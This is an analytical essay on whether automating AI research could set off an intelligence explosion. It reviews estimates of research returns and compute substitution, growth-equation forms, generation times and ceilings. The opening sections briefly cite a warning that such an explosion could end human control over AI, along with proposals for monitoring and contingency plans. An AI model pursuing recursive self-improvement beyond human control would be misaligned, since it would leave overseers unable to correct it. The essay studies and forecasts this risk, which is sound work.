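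Their argument is a version of the labour explosion. A few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems today, and copies of AI systems that could do this work would add the equivalent of millions more. As evidence that the process has begun, they cite Anthropic's self-report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

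The paper also contains figures that later evidence could contradict. The Chinese journalist Dong Jing, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026), reports that it cites central estimates of r, the returns to research, of about 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. If AI took over all of the research and the returns stayed about the same, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in roughly a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. (The five weeks are simply a year divided by ten, so they aren't a separate piece of evidence.)

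The researchers call the explosion uncertain. They accept that a shortage of hardware, difficulty in automating all of the research, or diminishing returns could slow or prevent it, as the Greek technology site InfoCom reported in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They also say that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. These statements are consistent, and both are much more careful than Good's "unquestionably".

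A critic could say that the authors are too careful. A claim that something could happen unless something else stops it rules out very little, and Hanson made the same complaint about Vinge's milder position. The tenfold figure rules out more. If AI took over all of the research and progress hardly sped up, the assumption about returns would have been wrong. The authors want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast AI is progressing. Those reports would help people test the assumption, which would partly meet Cowen's demand for testable models. They would do much less to test the paper's warning that an explosion could end human control over AI, since data on the speed of research don't show what the resulting systems will do.

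Some preparations don't require an agreed probability. In issue 473 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) describes a report from the research organisation RAND that starts from how little anyone knows about the next phase of takeoff. RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open, for instance on emergency plans and ways to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad. Hinton and colleagues likewise propose contingency plans and auditors inside AI companies. Such measures could be worth their cost even if an explosion is fairly unlikely, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has little force against them. The objection has much more force against Hinton and colleagues' proposal to limit how fast AI capabilities may grow, because a limit could cost a great deal if no explosion was coming.

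## How large the returns to AI research are

Hinton and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold speed-up depends on estimates of r, the returns to research. In the simplest model, an explosion requires only that r is above 1. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and its supply stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. The outcome therefore also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra AI labour can make up for scarce computing power.

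Good measurements of r and σ would settle most of the dispute over whether an explosion needs extreme parameter values. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The main attempt to measure σ gave about 2.6 under one set of assumptions and about zero under another.

### Estimating r from growth rates

Researchers can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately, so they don't need to know how often research teams duplicate each other's work, which would be very hard to measure directly. They pick a period in which AI efficiency grew at a roughly steady rate and divide that rate by the growth rate of research effort. This works because, in Jones's equation, when research effort grows steadily, technology grows λ/β times as fast. If efficiency doubled every nine months while effort doubled every twelve, r would be about 1.33.

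Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), comparing how fast efficiency doubled in particular areas of AI with the growth of research inputs. Tadepalli lists their figures alongside his own and estimates from Davidson and Thomas Houlden, from Ege Erdil and colleagues, and from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

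| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

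Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. Several of the six estimates use the same records of AI progress, so they aren't all independent.

The weakest part of these calculations is the measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers, on the assumption that more productive researchers publish more. For language models, they counted papers on language processing and so missed useful work in other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on "residual connections", which came largely from computer vision. Adding every computer vision paper would not fix this, because most have nothing to do with language models.

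Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, their estimate of its share of research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of language models grew about threefold a year. These figures imply an r of roughly 0.96, about half the value they got from paper counts for the same technology.

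This measure is incomplete too, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r, perhaps back above 1.

The data on results are not much better. Ho and Whitfill had an average rate of efficiency growth instead of yearly figures, so they had to assume that growth was steady. They note that it may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

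### Whether computing power would hold AI labour back

All of these estimates use r above 1 as the threshold for an explosion. That threshold is correct only if AI labour can largely replace computing power in research. If it can't, millions of AI researchers may not have enough computing power to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the threshold changes with σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can keep raising research effort with the same computing power, and the usual threshold of r above 1 applies. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour still raises research effort, but less than proportionally. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give computing power, r has to be above 3 for an explosion, which is the same as dividing every estimate of r by three. All the central estimates in the table from Davidson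 and Houlden downwards would then fall below the threshold.

If σ is below 1, the amount of computing power limits research effort, however much labour is added. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power start out equally important, a million times as much AI labour would not quite double research effort. Once effort is close to its limit, further gains in efficiency add almost nothing to it, but each new idea is still harder to find than the last, so progress slows whatever the value of r.

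An explosion could still happen if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier to find, so that β was negative. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. Thorstad's figures for agriculture and semiconductors are also evidence against a negative β. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of software and AI algorithms suggest past discoveries alone are not enough to accelerate progress.

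Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from AI companies' spending. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily substitute one for the other should then buy a lot more computing power per employee, and the size of that increase gives σ. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek.

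Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that labour can easily replace computing power. But this version assumes that a given amount of computing power stays equally useful as the best models grow. Researchers may need to test their ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those tests get more expensive as the best models get larger. In a second version, they replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress.

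Random error can't explain the gap between 2.58 and −0.10. Even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu calculated by simulation, 0.66 and 0.42, the 95 percent intervals stay on opposite sides of 1. The answer depends on which version describes AI research better, and the data are too poor to show which one does. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each company's research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent one-third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

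This assumption is especially damaging to the second version. If research computing is always one-third of training computing, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data, which makes it hard to estimate how well labour substitutes for experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version has a different problem. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should have left σ unchanged, but σ fell from well above 1 to about zero.

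Other evidence on σ is indirect. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude. If σ were well below 1, one of the two should have become a hard bottleneck by now, and neither has. Davidson found this persuasive and moved towards a higher σ, but he thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number may not have changed nearly as much.

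Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, gives evidence in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that near-frontier experiments matter. He reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. If that holds for future discoveries, a laboratory with fixed computing power will have trouble finding the improvements it most needs.

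If σ is below 1, AI research cannot accelerate forever, but it could still speed up greatly. The maximum speed-up depends on σ and on how important computing power is at the start. The table shows the largest multiple by which unlimited AI labour could increase research effort in a model like Whitfill and Wu's.

| σ | Computing power has a weight of one-half | Computing power has a weight of two-thirds |
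|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.95 | about 520,000 times | about 2,200 times |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Davidson's post gives a figure of about 30 for the second row. If research never involved duplication, a laboratory at that ceiling could make a year's progress in about twelve days. But a laboratory would need an enormous workforce to get near the ceiling. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort only about tenfold.

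The threshold at 1 is therefore less sharp in practice than in the algebra. A σ of 0.95 prevents an explosion in the long run but hardly limits the process for the first several orders of magnitude, while a σ of 0.5 stops it almost at once. Critics who argue that computing bottlenecks would prevent an explosion need evidence that σ is well below 1, and Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is too weak to provide it.

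### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli asks instead how far AI labour can replace people, and reports that no direct estimate of this elasticity of substitution exists either. In his task model, "capability" is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. An AI system's improvement on a task it could already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

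Capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly, because either one can limit research. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers might have enough computing power to run AI equivalent to 9,000 more. If the AI learns to do more kinds of task but doesn't become more efficient, the same 9,000 have to cover more work, and the laboratory can never get more than 10,000 researchers' worth of effort.

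If efficiency rises without limit but AI can still do only 90 percent of the tasks, people have to do the other 10 percent. If extra work on one task can't compensate at all for too little work on another (σ of 0), total research effort can't exceed ten times what the people could manage alone, the same limit as in Thorstad's example of a computer program. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. Research can keep accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough to keep raising the limit.

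Tadepalli expresses each condition as a rate of return that has to be above 1. The efficiency return is the familiar r, applied to the cost of running AI. The capability return is how many times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

#### The efficiency return

Tadepalli calculates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research labour. Staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022 suggest that labour has grown at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold annually. His efficiency growth rate, 0.92, is a weighted average of four estimates that would give very different returns if used separately.

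| Evidence on efficiency | Growth rate per year | Weight | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train image classifiers to a fixed level | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Part of the gain in training language models that does not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
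| Weighted average | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

Tadepalli gives the most weight to the estimate based on the cost of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a company can run. But this estimate comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half. The other three estimates measure training and cover roughly a decade.

The lowest figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run. This may be the best quantitative evidence for the critics, because if most past gains came from using new algorithms at ever larger scale, gains may come much more slowly when computing power stops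 growing.

The return may be higher than 0.10. Large AI companies already train at very large scale, so an innovation that works only at that scale would still help them if their computing power stopped growing. Progress has also been fast at a fixed, modest level of performance. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a rate of about 0.94 a year, close to Tadepalli's average. If he had left out the lowest figure and kept the other weights in proportion, his efficiency return would have been about 1.26.

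His choice of denominator matters about as much. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort raises the growth rate of effort from 0.86 to about 1.15, which lowers the efficiency return to 0.80. The two choices give opposite answers, though neither is extreme.

#### The capability return

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli can't directly measure how quickly AI is taking them over. Instead, he uses time horizons from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR found that the horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He counts only the software share because an explosion in software would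 have to happen without more computing power.

To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, he fits a curve to the human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's tests and assumes that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, far above the threshold.

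Only 15 of the 96 tasks are longer than four hours, and those 15 determine the curve. When Tadepalli started the curve at one hour, which added 12 tasks, doubling the horizon automated only about 30 percent of the remaining work. That reduces the capability return to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead, so that tasks can't substitute for one another, reduces it to about 1.3. Both changes together reduce it to about 0.5. The capability condition can therefore fail, but only under more than one pessimistic assumption.

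METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and require little background knowledge. Research often has none of these features. If AI is worse at messy tasks than METR's tests suggest, it may take over research more slowly than the curve implies.

#### The simulation

Tadepalli gave each of his six inputs a range, drew values from those ranges 200,000 times, and checked each time whether both returns were above 1.

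| | Central inputs | Median of draws | 95 percent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The median capability return is 2.01, much lower than 3.45, because Tadepalli's central values for σ and the task-length curve lie in the upper parts of their ranges. The 3.45 is therefore rather favourable, although 2.01 would still be enough.

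An explosion occurred in 49 percent of draws. In 37 percent, AI took over tasks quickly enough but efficiency grew too slowly. The reverse happened in 7 percent, and both conditions failed in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli chose the ranges for these draws to cover the published evidence. He says the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, and he thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

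He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs combined. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

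Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power for training new models or running experiments. A shortage for either purpose could stop an explosion even if both returns were well above 1, so in this respect the model may make an explosion look easier than it is.

Other omissions work in the opposite direction. The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe fully automated research. It also treats an AI system with better judgment than any human researcher as merely more efficient. A system that could reliably pick the most promising experiments might get far more out of the same computers, and some forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on that.

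### Evidence from AI research today

Economists looked for signs of a singularity well before AI systems did much research. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus tested national statistics for signs such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests are now mainly of historical interest. They would also be slow to detect an explosion that began inside a few AI companies, because the effects would have to spread through the economy before appearing in the statistics.

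Cunningham and colleagues directly study the feedback loop in AI research, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Their condition requires the effect of this loop and the effect of past discoveries on new ones to add up to more than 1. If past discoveries contribute 0.5, for example, the loop has to contribute more than 0.5. The strength of the loop is the product of its links, so one weak link can keep it below that level even when the others are strong.

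They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. They calculate from existing data that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest the gain has been around 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The difference compounds, so after a ten-point rise, research would be about 2.4 times as productive at 9 percent per point and about four times as productive at 15 percent.

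On these figures, AI research is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the 9 percent has been rising, and do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. The figure is rough, because reports by people who use AI at work can overstate or understate how much it speeds up the research itself. Two of the authors wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and a first draft. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power, and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

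The 9 percent figure is compatible with Tadepalli's simulation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people still do much of the work, whereas Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if efficiency and capability kept improving as they have. The loop could be too weak today and cross the threshold after AI has taken over more tasks.

AI companies' own figures are consistent with a real but still weak feedback loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI already speeds up the company's work but can't yet design and develop its successor without people. Anthropic later put the share of its research and development that AI leads at 26 percent. Tadepalli explains that the company calculated this figure by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by the staff time spent on it.

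His formula for the limit set by human-only tasks gives an idea of what 26 percent could mean. If AI did only that share of the tasks, instantly and for free, research effort would rise to at most 1.35 times its level without AI if σ is 0, and about 2.2 times if σ is 0.61. This calculation ignores the help that AI gives people on the other 74 percent, so the true effect could be larger. But it shows why a company can truthfully report a rapid rise in automation without its research becoming many times faster. With σ at 0.61, the limit would be about 35 times at 75 percent automation and about 370 times at 90 percent, so slow progress now is weak evidence about what would happen at those levels.

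### What companies could measure

AI companies already have, or could easily collect, some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Tadepalli found the rate of efficiency improvement to be the most important quantity. The spending figures would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to apply to every company.

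Better records would still cover a period in which staff and computing power were both growing fast. In a software explosion, AI labour would rise hugely while computing power stayed fixed, and no company has experienced that. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend experiments. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much they discover, which would directly test whether computing power is a bottleneck. It could also check how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If small tests are reliable, a shortage of computing power matters much less. Ho and Whitfill warn that the second experiment requires a training run at the largest scale, which very few organisations can afford.

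One reader of their post doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research. The reader preferred to study what stops AI from doing the tasks involved in AI research, such as its difficulty learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job. That work would help assess Tadepalli's capability condition, but it would reveal little about efficiency or computing power, where the present evidence is weakest.

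### Whether a value above the threshold is extreme

An r slightly above 1 is close to the middle of the published estimates, which come from historical data in which ideas were already getting harder to find. An explosion therefore does not require implausible returns to research, at least if AI labour can easily replace computing power. But nobody has shown that r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's own data give 1.89 or about 0.96, depending on how they measure research effort, and Tadepalli's central estimate would fall below the threshold if it were 7 percent lower. The complaint that forecasts are too sensitive to values that nobody can measure well is correct for r.

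The evidence on σ is weaker, and σ determines how large r has to be. The best available study doesn't establish whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is exactly 1 and computing power has a weight of two-thirds, r has to be above 3. That is higher than every central estimate and near the top of any range that includes it, so critics could fairly call the required value extreme in that case.

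## Whether the result depends on the form of the equation

The estimates of r assume that the speed of AI progress is proportional to a power of AI's current level, as in dA/dt = kA^p. If AI research follows some other equation, a forecaster could measure every parameter correctly and still get the wrong answer.

Sandberg's account of models by Hans Moravec includes two equations that show how much the result can depend on the form of the equation. In both, X is the world's stock of knowledge and starts at 1. They differ only in whether the logarithm is squared.

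| Time | X if dX/dt = X(1 + log X) | X if dX/dt = X(1 + (log X)²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| 1.57 | 45 | infinite |

For about the first 70 percent of this period, the equation that never reaches infinity gives the higher value. Someone with data only up to time 1 would see two similar curves and might well guess wrong about which one was heading for infinity. Neither equation contains an extreme parameter value. The infinity comes from squaring the logarithm, which looks like a technical detail.

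### The equations people have tried

Sandberg's survey covers 13 kinds of model and five kinds of attempt to fit curves to history. They include straight lines, S-curves, hyperbolas and double exponentials, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. In one family of curves, growth accelerates towards a critical date while oscillating faster and faster.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. The forecaster Theodore Modis collected turning points in evolution and found that an S-curve fitted the growth of complexity best, with the present about halfway along. The futurist Ray Kurzweil replotted Modis's data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Sandberg warns that people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. He also mentions a formula, based on five data points, in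 which the dates of fundamental changes in human thought converge on 2053.

Kurzweil's growth model gives a double exponential because he assumed that computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate, whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg points out that if more knowledge increased those resources at all, the model would reach infinity in finite time. Kurzweil thought infinite knowledge was implausible in a finite world, which is partly why he preferred equations without a singularity.

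Sandberg's most solid finding is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, whether the model describes an economy, information or the size of a system. This is some evidence that steep growth doesn't depend on one peculiar equation. But he also says that growth models tend to produce at least exponential growth, so rapid growth in many of them is unsurprising. The important question is whether a model that closely matches reality also produces it.

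### When an equation reaches infinity

Ord replaces kA^p with f(A), which stands for any rule that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

At speed f(A), a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, to infinity gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

The equation has a finite-time singularity if this total is finite and the speed f(A) stays above zero throughout. If f(A) falls to zero, A stops growing at a finite level. If the total is infinite, A is finite at every date, however fast it rises.

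The total is finite when f(A) = A², and infinite when f(A) = A, where every doubling takes equally long.

Ord's main example lies between these two. When f(A) = A log A, every squaring takes equally long, so A takes as much time to go from 2 to 4 as from 4 to 16 or from 16 to 256. A would need infinitely many squarings to reach infinity, so it never gets there. But its percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential.

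If A starts at 2 and squares once a year, it exceeds four billion after five years and has 309 digits after ten. Proof that AI followed this equation would rule out a finite-time singularity, but it would hardly rule out an explosion.

### Ord's answer to the knife-edge argument

According to the knife-edge argument, p is very unlikely to be exactly 1, so growth must either reach infinity in finite time or fall behind an exponential. Growth at the rate A log A does neither, and no value of p produces it. Ord grants that if the equation must be a power law and p is a random number, growth of this kind looks extremely unlikely, but he replies that this conclusion depends mostly on the choice of a power law. A forecaster who doesn't know the form of the equation should give some probability to A log A as well.

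He also suggests how it could arise. Each AI researcher might contribute in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers, because they benefit a little from one another's work. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then double what each contributes. Kurzweil had earlier argued similarly that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users.

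Ord concedes that the range of such equations is narrow, and that duplicated effort or ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth outside it. His reply weakens the knife-edge argument without making steady exponential growth any more likely. His stronger reason for doubting that growth would approach infinity is that each round of improvement takes time.

### How much a limited range of data can show

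Whether the total time to infinity is finite depends on f(A) at every level, including levels that AI hasn't reached. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can't establish or rule out an explosion unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion.

Consider dA/dt = kA^0.9 log A. The percentage growth rate rises until A reaches about 22,000, then falls for good. Anyone who measured the returns before then and fitted a power law would find an exponent above 1 and predict an infinity that never comes. (The forecaster would still have been right to expect accelerating growth over a very large range.)

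A measure's growth rate can keep rising without the measure ever becoming infinite. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, a forecaster who considered only power laws would infer a finite-time singularity. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow about 310-fold in a year and remain finite at every later date.

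The data may also come too late to be useful. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers an ideal observer who sees each improvement as it arrives and must decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate or accelerating. The observer already knows the starting rate and how strong any acceleration would be. If each improvement doubles capability and p is 1.39, the paper's formula implies that the observer needs to see about eight or nine improvements to keep the risk of error at 5 percent. By then, roughly 90 percent of the expected time to infinity has passed. If each improvement raises capability by 1 percent, the observer needs to see about 130 of them, but only around 40 percent of the expected time has passed by then. Real observers know much less, so they would usually need more data.

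The choice of measure can also create an infinity. If a machine improves until it never fails, its average time between failures becomes infinite, although its reliability has only risen to 100 percent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. If the time horizon became infinite, AI would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's tests, but it might still be bad at creative work or at learning from few examples.

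### Generation time

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, but AI improves in rounds. Developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time.

Suppose each cycle doubles capability. If every cycle takes 26 weeks, growth is exponential and capability quadruples every year. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the one before, the cycles last 26, 13, 6.5 weeks and so on. These add up to 52 weeks, so capability becomes infinite at week 52.

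Now suppose that no cycle can take less than a week. The first five cycles get shorter and end after about 50 weeks. The sixth would have taken less than a week, so it takes a full week, and capability doubles weekly from then on. The table compares different minimum times.

| Shortest possible cycle | When cycles stop getting shorter | Rise in capability by then | When capability has risen a millionfold |
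|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | at the start | none | week 520 |
| 4 weeks | week 46 | 8-fold | week 114 |
| 1 week | week 50 | 32-fold | week 65 |
| 1 day | week 52 | 256-fold | week 54 |
| no minimum | never | not applicable | just before week 52 |

Any minimum removes the infinity, but a one-week minimum delays a millionfold rise by only about three months. A four-week minimum delays it by more than a year.

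Ord proves that when progress comes in cycles, a finite-time singularity requires both that the cycle times add up to a finite total and that capability grow without limit as the cycles continue. Bigger gains per cycle can't make up for cycles that shorten too slowly. If the cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time has no limit, so capability stays finite at every date however much each cycle adds.

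Shrinking *doubling* times are therefore not enough to produce a singularity. If every cycle takes 26 weeks but multiplies capability by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16, and so on, the doubling time falls from 26 weeks to 6.5 within two years, and capability rises 1,024-fold. But capability is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of cycles can finish by then.

Li and colleagues found much the same in a version of Jones's equation where improvements help with research only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. In their illustration, r is 1.386 and capability initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, it becomes infinite after about 17 months. A three-month delay prevents this, though in the long run capability still squares roughly every 6.4 months. The proof assumes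 that all the AI labour used in research comes from systems that have been through the delay, so it doesn't cover a laboratory where some improvements speed up research at once.

Ord thinks the generation time, or length of a cycle, is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing the next method of printing computer chips takes decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI system might improve the software around it, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects such quick improvements to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same. This is a good argument for some minimum above zero, but it doesn't establish whether that minimum is a month or an hour. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would be a first step toward finding out.

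### Ceilings

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can rise, while a ceiling limits how high it can go. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Silicon chips and neural networks may have lower ceilings that other kinds of hardware and algorithms wouldn't. Training data may lack knowledge that nobody has written down. The process may also stop much earlier because of flaws in the AI that starts it.

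If an intelligence explosion can stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, we can't infer that the resulting system will be all-knowing or perfectly rational. People who assume that an explosion ends only at those limits sometimes make this inference when forecasting the world after takeoff. Two explosions that start from different systems may then also end at different levels.

Ord finds it plausible that growth during an explosion would accelerate while automation shortens the cycles, settle into a fast exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally level off near a ceiling. A curve fitted to the accelerating phase would give wrong predictions for the later phases.

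### Why early data rarely show where a curve will bend

AI growth may well follow an S-curve, as critics often say apparent explosions do, but this is hard to turn into a forecast. In the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth that would be 100 percent a year without a ceiling is instead 99 percent, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide.

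Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain that early data reveal a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about the force that will eventually slow it. They construct curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half of their ceiling. Before that point, even perfect data could not show whether the ceiling was a little over twice the present level or thousands of times higher. They also simulate two epidemics whose populations differ in immunity and incubation time. The case counts are the same for about 18 days and then diverge sharply.

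The record of real forecasts is poor. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent peak while production kept rising, even though nobody doubted that oil was finite. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper forecast that Covid-19 would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in all. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had been at least ten times as many infections.

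They found that such forecasts typically put the bend too close to the present and are very uncertain about the ceiling. Early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, whatever that level is. None of their cases involves AI, but the mathematical problem is the same for any process with an unknown ceiling. Better forecasts need independent evidence about the ceiling or what slows growth. The total population, for instance, sets an upper limit on how many people an epidemic can infect.

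Because the data can't locate a ceiling, it is hard for critics to argue that AI progress is about to level off unless they can identify the obstacle and show roughly when it will start to matter. Forecasters who extend the curve upwards can't use the data to show that the ceiling is far away, either.

### A short-lived model with a large range

Ord defends models that predict an infinity by arguing that one might fit for only a short time but over a very large range of capability. The size of that range depends on what ends the fit. The model may work for most of the rise in capability if a ceiling ends it, but the range can be small if a minimum generation time does. In the example with a minimum of one week, the halving pattern holds for 50 of the 52 weeks before the predicted infinity but covers only a 32-fold rise. Even if cycles could shrink to an hour, the pattern would cover only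 about an 8,000-fold rise. The range would be larger if each cycle brought much more than a doubling.

The rest of the rise then depends on the rate of ordinary exponential growth, such as one doubling a week or one an hour, and on how long that growth can continue. How capable AI becomes depends more on the limit to growth than on whether growth up to that limit is exponential or faster.

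## What follows from not knowing a parameter

Published estimates of r, the returns to AI research, fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion, and early data rarely show where a growth curve will bend. Some people conclude that nobody can say anything about takeoff, and others that nothing dramatic will happen. Yudkowsky started from much the same ignorance in 2008 but argued that an extreme outcome is likely, because nobody has a good reason to expect a moderate one.

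### Yudkowsky's antiprediction

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky used the term "antiprediction" for a forecast that sounds startling but makes only a weak claim. He gave the example of a man who told a reporter that his chances in a new Australian lottery were "fifty-fifty", since he would either win or not. The man was relying on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. He should have applied it to the millions of combinations of balls, only one of which wins. Telling him "You won't win" takes no special knowledge, even though it sounds confident.

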